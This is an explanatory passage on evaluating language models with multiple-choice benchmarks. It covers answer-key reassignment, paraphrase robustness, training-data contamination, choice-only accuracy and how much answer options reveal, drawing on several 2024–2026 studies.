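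When a four-option item has a new key, the old key is one of three wrong options, so a third of random mistakes would land on it. A much higher share suggests that the model is following a cue or remembers the original answer. *LastingBench* (2025) used a language model to rewrite questions about passages so that they contradicted the originals. On HotpotQA, one of the datasets, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of the altered questions, although it was allowed to say that it didn't know. The old key may also attract mistakes because it fits the topic best, so the team should compare the model's errors with people's.

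### How much rewording alone can change

Models often lose a few points when only the wording of the questions changes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini paraphrase about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, five times each. They kept the options and their order the same and tested 34 models. On MMLU, 28 of the models scored higher with the original wording than with a typical mix of paraphrases, five scored about the same, and one scored lower. The models' ranking barely changed.

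Lunardi and colleagues suspect that memorisation explains some of the losses, because more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks. But that trend is based on six benchmarks and wasn't statistically significant. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. The researchers prompted GPT-4o mini to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", which could alter an unfinished stem, and they hadn't yet checked the paraphrases by hand.

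In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) checked their paraphrases more carefully, although their questions had no answer options. They used two automatic filters to reject paraphrases that changed the meaning, then had people review about 1,250 pairs. The reviewers agreed 92% to 98% of the time that both versions had the same meaning. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, every model lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points.

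Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. Answers to up to 23% of questions changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. A model that answers a question correctly before rewording and incorrectly afterwards may therefore not have memorised it.

A 13-point drop is more than rewording usually causes, but rewording could easily account for a third of it. The items that keep their original correct answer show how much rewording affects scores on a particular benchmark.

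### Memory of the published items

Balepur and colleagues found in 2024 that memorisation alone didn't explain how models answered from the options. But Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models on six benchmarks in *Does Question Really Matter?* and argue that the main cause is data contamination, meaning that the test items were in the models' training data.

In one experiment, Cao and colleagues kept each correct answer but replaced its distractors with wrong options from other items on the same subject. On MMLU, Qwen2-72B's choice-only accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. A model that relied only on the wording of the correct answer should still have picked it, so they infer that the model had memorised the original sets of options. But a model that compares the options, or uses them to guess the question, would also do worse with new distractors, so the result doesn't show whether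 the model used memory or reasoning.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They took 30 MMLU subjects, trained LLaMA-2-7B on the items from 15 of them, and tested it on all 30 without the questions:

| Subjects | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 used for training | 30.8% | 63.1% |
| 15 not used for training | 27.7% | 36.5% |

Training a model on the test items doubled its choice-only accuracy, and most of the gain was in subjects included in the training. Memorization can therefore produce high choice-only scores. It is less clear whether it explains the scores of ordinary models, because deliberate training on a benchmark is probably much heavier exposure than a few copies on the web.

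The model also gained almost 9 points on subjects it hadn't trained on, which memory of those items can't explain. It probably learned some general cues or got better at the format. Its score of 36.5% is close to the 39% that Chandak and colleagues' classifier reached on unseen MMLU items. Memory and cues therefore both seem to matter.

Cao and colleagues then turned the choice-only test into a detector for memorised items. The detector shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item if the model finds the correct answer at least twice. They trained a model on 5,000 HellaSwag items, then tested the detector on those items mixed with 5,000 MMLU items the model hadn't trained on. The detector flagged 85% of the trained items, and 76% of the items it flagged were trained items. But HellaSwag has much stronger cues than MMLU, and training on it would teach the model those cues, so the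 detector may partly have been distinguishing the two benchmarks. Using other HellaSwag items as the untrained set would have been a fairer test.

They also deleted every item that the detector flagged for any of the models. On HellaSwag, the models' ordinary scores fell by an average of 23 points. This doesn't show that 23 points came from memory or cues, because items that a model can answer from the options alone may be easier in general. Deleting them could therefore lower the score of a model that always uses the question.

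Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, tried to make memory useless by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers". That phrase then becomes the key, and it has no connection to anything the model has read about the question. (*WiCkeD*, by contrast, replaces a random option.) Scores fell sharply:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the key replaced |
|---|---|---|
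| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on a set of unpublished university-entrance questions. Memorization of the test items can't explain the loss on the unpublished set. The difference between the two losses is small, and it could have causes other than memorization because the two exams cover different subjects.

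Sánchez Salido and colleagues also expected larger losses in each exam's original language, because models are more likely to have seen that version. Average losses were instead slightly larger in translation. On MMLU, the loss was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been avoiding "None of the other answers". A model that never picks that phrase would score zero regardless of its ability. Rejecting every other option may also be harder than recognising a correct one, but the study has no human scores to show how much harder. Answer reassignment doesn't depend on whether a model avoids the phrase, because the new correct answer is an ordinary option from the same list.

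A comparison between published and unpublished items has to allow for differences in difficulty. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues searched the web for benchmark items. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items found online and 75% on the rest, as expected if they had memorised some of the online items. But they averaged 74% on the SAT questions found online and 79% on the others. Items that appear on study websites may be easier or harder than the rest. The invented example therefore compares how far each set's scores fall, not the scores themselves.

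### Guessing that takes knowledge

The 3 points attributed to cues in that example may not all come from superficial tricks. In a 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues sorted the strategies in 180 reasoning traces from models that saw only the options of ARC items. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, looked for patterns among the options, guessed the question or ruled out false statements. One model used the kind of biology that such an item is meant to test, rejecting options about food chains because spiders don't eat grass and rabbits don't eat mice.

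Shallow reasoning was also more likely to lead to a wrong answer. The guessed questions matched the real ones about as often on MMLU as on ARC, at 77% when the models chose the key and 13% when they missed it.

This evidence has limits. Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, although GPT-5 could predict the chosen option from it more than 90% of the time. A model that seems to infer a question may instead have memorized it. None of the guessed questions matched the original word for word, but that doesn't rule out the model having memorized it less exactly.

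*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports similar behaviour in reading comprehension. The researchers removed both the passage and the question, and models still beat the majority baseline on five benchmarks. They then had models choose answers either by discarding distractors one by one or by inventing a passage that would make an option correct. Accuracy with each method was close to ordinary choice-only accuracy. Models may plausibly do something similar by default, but this result doesn't prove it, since different methods can produce similar scores.

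The case for removing these cues therefore depends on what the benchmark is for. In a science test, reassignment removes points earned through knowledge as well as points earned through tricks. If most of a benchmark's cues take real knowledge to use, writing thousands of new question stems may not be worth the effort. For shallow cues, it may be enough to replace an option that stands out.

The argument for removing the cues is much stronger for reading tests. These tests are meant to measure whether a model can read a particular passage, but a model that guesses what the passage says from the options shows only that it knows what passages usually say. The same applies to questions about images and videos.

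### What the options give away once the question is visible

Choice-only accuracy at chance means only that the options reveal nothing by themselves. Once a model can see the question, it can use the two together. Take this item:

Which number solves $x^3 - 4x = 15$? The options are 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A model that doesn't know how to solve a cubic equation can still try each option and find that 3 works. Reassignment doesn't prevent this, because if the draw picks 4, the writer changes 15 to 48 and the same method finds the new answer. Reassignment doesn't prevent elimination either. A model that can rule out two of the three distractors in every item and guesses between the remaining options will score 50% without knowing any of the answers.

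*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* measured this effect with 27 models and 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to write their own answer. Picking the option closest to an answer they had already worked out accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Strict automatic grading of the written answers may also have widened the gap.

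To separate what the options reveal alone from what they add to the question, the researchers used a two-stage test. The model first reasons about the question without the options, then sees them and must choose immediately. They calculated

$$E = (A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{options}}) - \left(A_{\text{before}} - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $A_{\text{both}}$ is accuracy when the model reasons with the question and options in view, $A_{\text{options}}$ is choice-only accuracy, and $A_{\text{before}}$ is accuracy when it reasons before seeing the options. (They counted an item as correct in $A_{\text{before}}$ if the model either wrote the right answer or chose the right option.) With scores of 90%, 35% and 75% on four-option items, $E$ is 5 points. It was positive for all but one of the models they could test this way.

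Subtracting all of the choice-only success probably makes $E$ too small, because a model would have known some of those answers anyway. After a uniform draw, this problem disappears. Choice-only accuracy is then $1/k$, and the formula reduces to

$$E = A_{\text{both}} - A_{\text{before}}$$

A team with a reassigned benchmark can therefore measure how much the options still help by running each item twice. The test works only if the model can choose an option without reasoning again. Many reasoning models can't do this, but the researchers could switch reasoning off in the Qwen3 models for the second stage.

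The stems also have to make sense without the options. When the researchers removed MMLU-Pro questions that didn't, 7,130 of the 12,032 were left. Reassignment could raise that share, because the writer is producing a new stem anyway and can avoid phrases like "which of the following". The same items could then serve as multiple-choice questions, as open questions, and in the two-stage test.

On questions about images, a model with a low choice-only score can still answer many more items from the question and options without the image. Wang and colleagues tested open models on six sets of medical image questions. The models averaged 29.7% from the options alone and 54.0% from the question and options. Adding the image raised the average only to 62.6%. New stems could lower the choice-only score to chance and still leave most of the items answerable without the image.

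### Comparing the new scores with published ones

Even if every new key is right, a score of 72% on the reassigned benchmark and a score of 85% on the original don't measure the same thing. The new stems may test different facts or skills, and the items left out because they were too hard to rewrite may have come mostly from a few subjects. A team can reduce these differences, but not eliminate them, by keeping the number of items per subject the same and asking experts to match the original difficulty.

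Subtracting 13 points from every old score would not correct them, since a model that had memorised many items might lose 20 points and one that had never seen them might lose 5. Balepur and Rudinger found that models kept nearly the same order on contrast pairs, so an old ranking may still be a reasonable guide when the scores are far apart, but it is little help when they differ by only a point or two.

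A fair comparison requires running the older models again on the new items, but some of those models are no longer available. A team should therefore publish the reassigned version under a new name, with scores on both versions for as many models as it can still run. Otherwise, readers may mistake the change in the test for a decline in the models.
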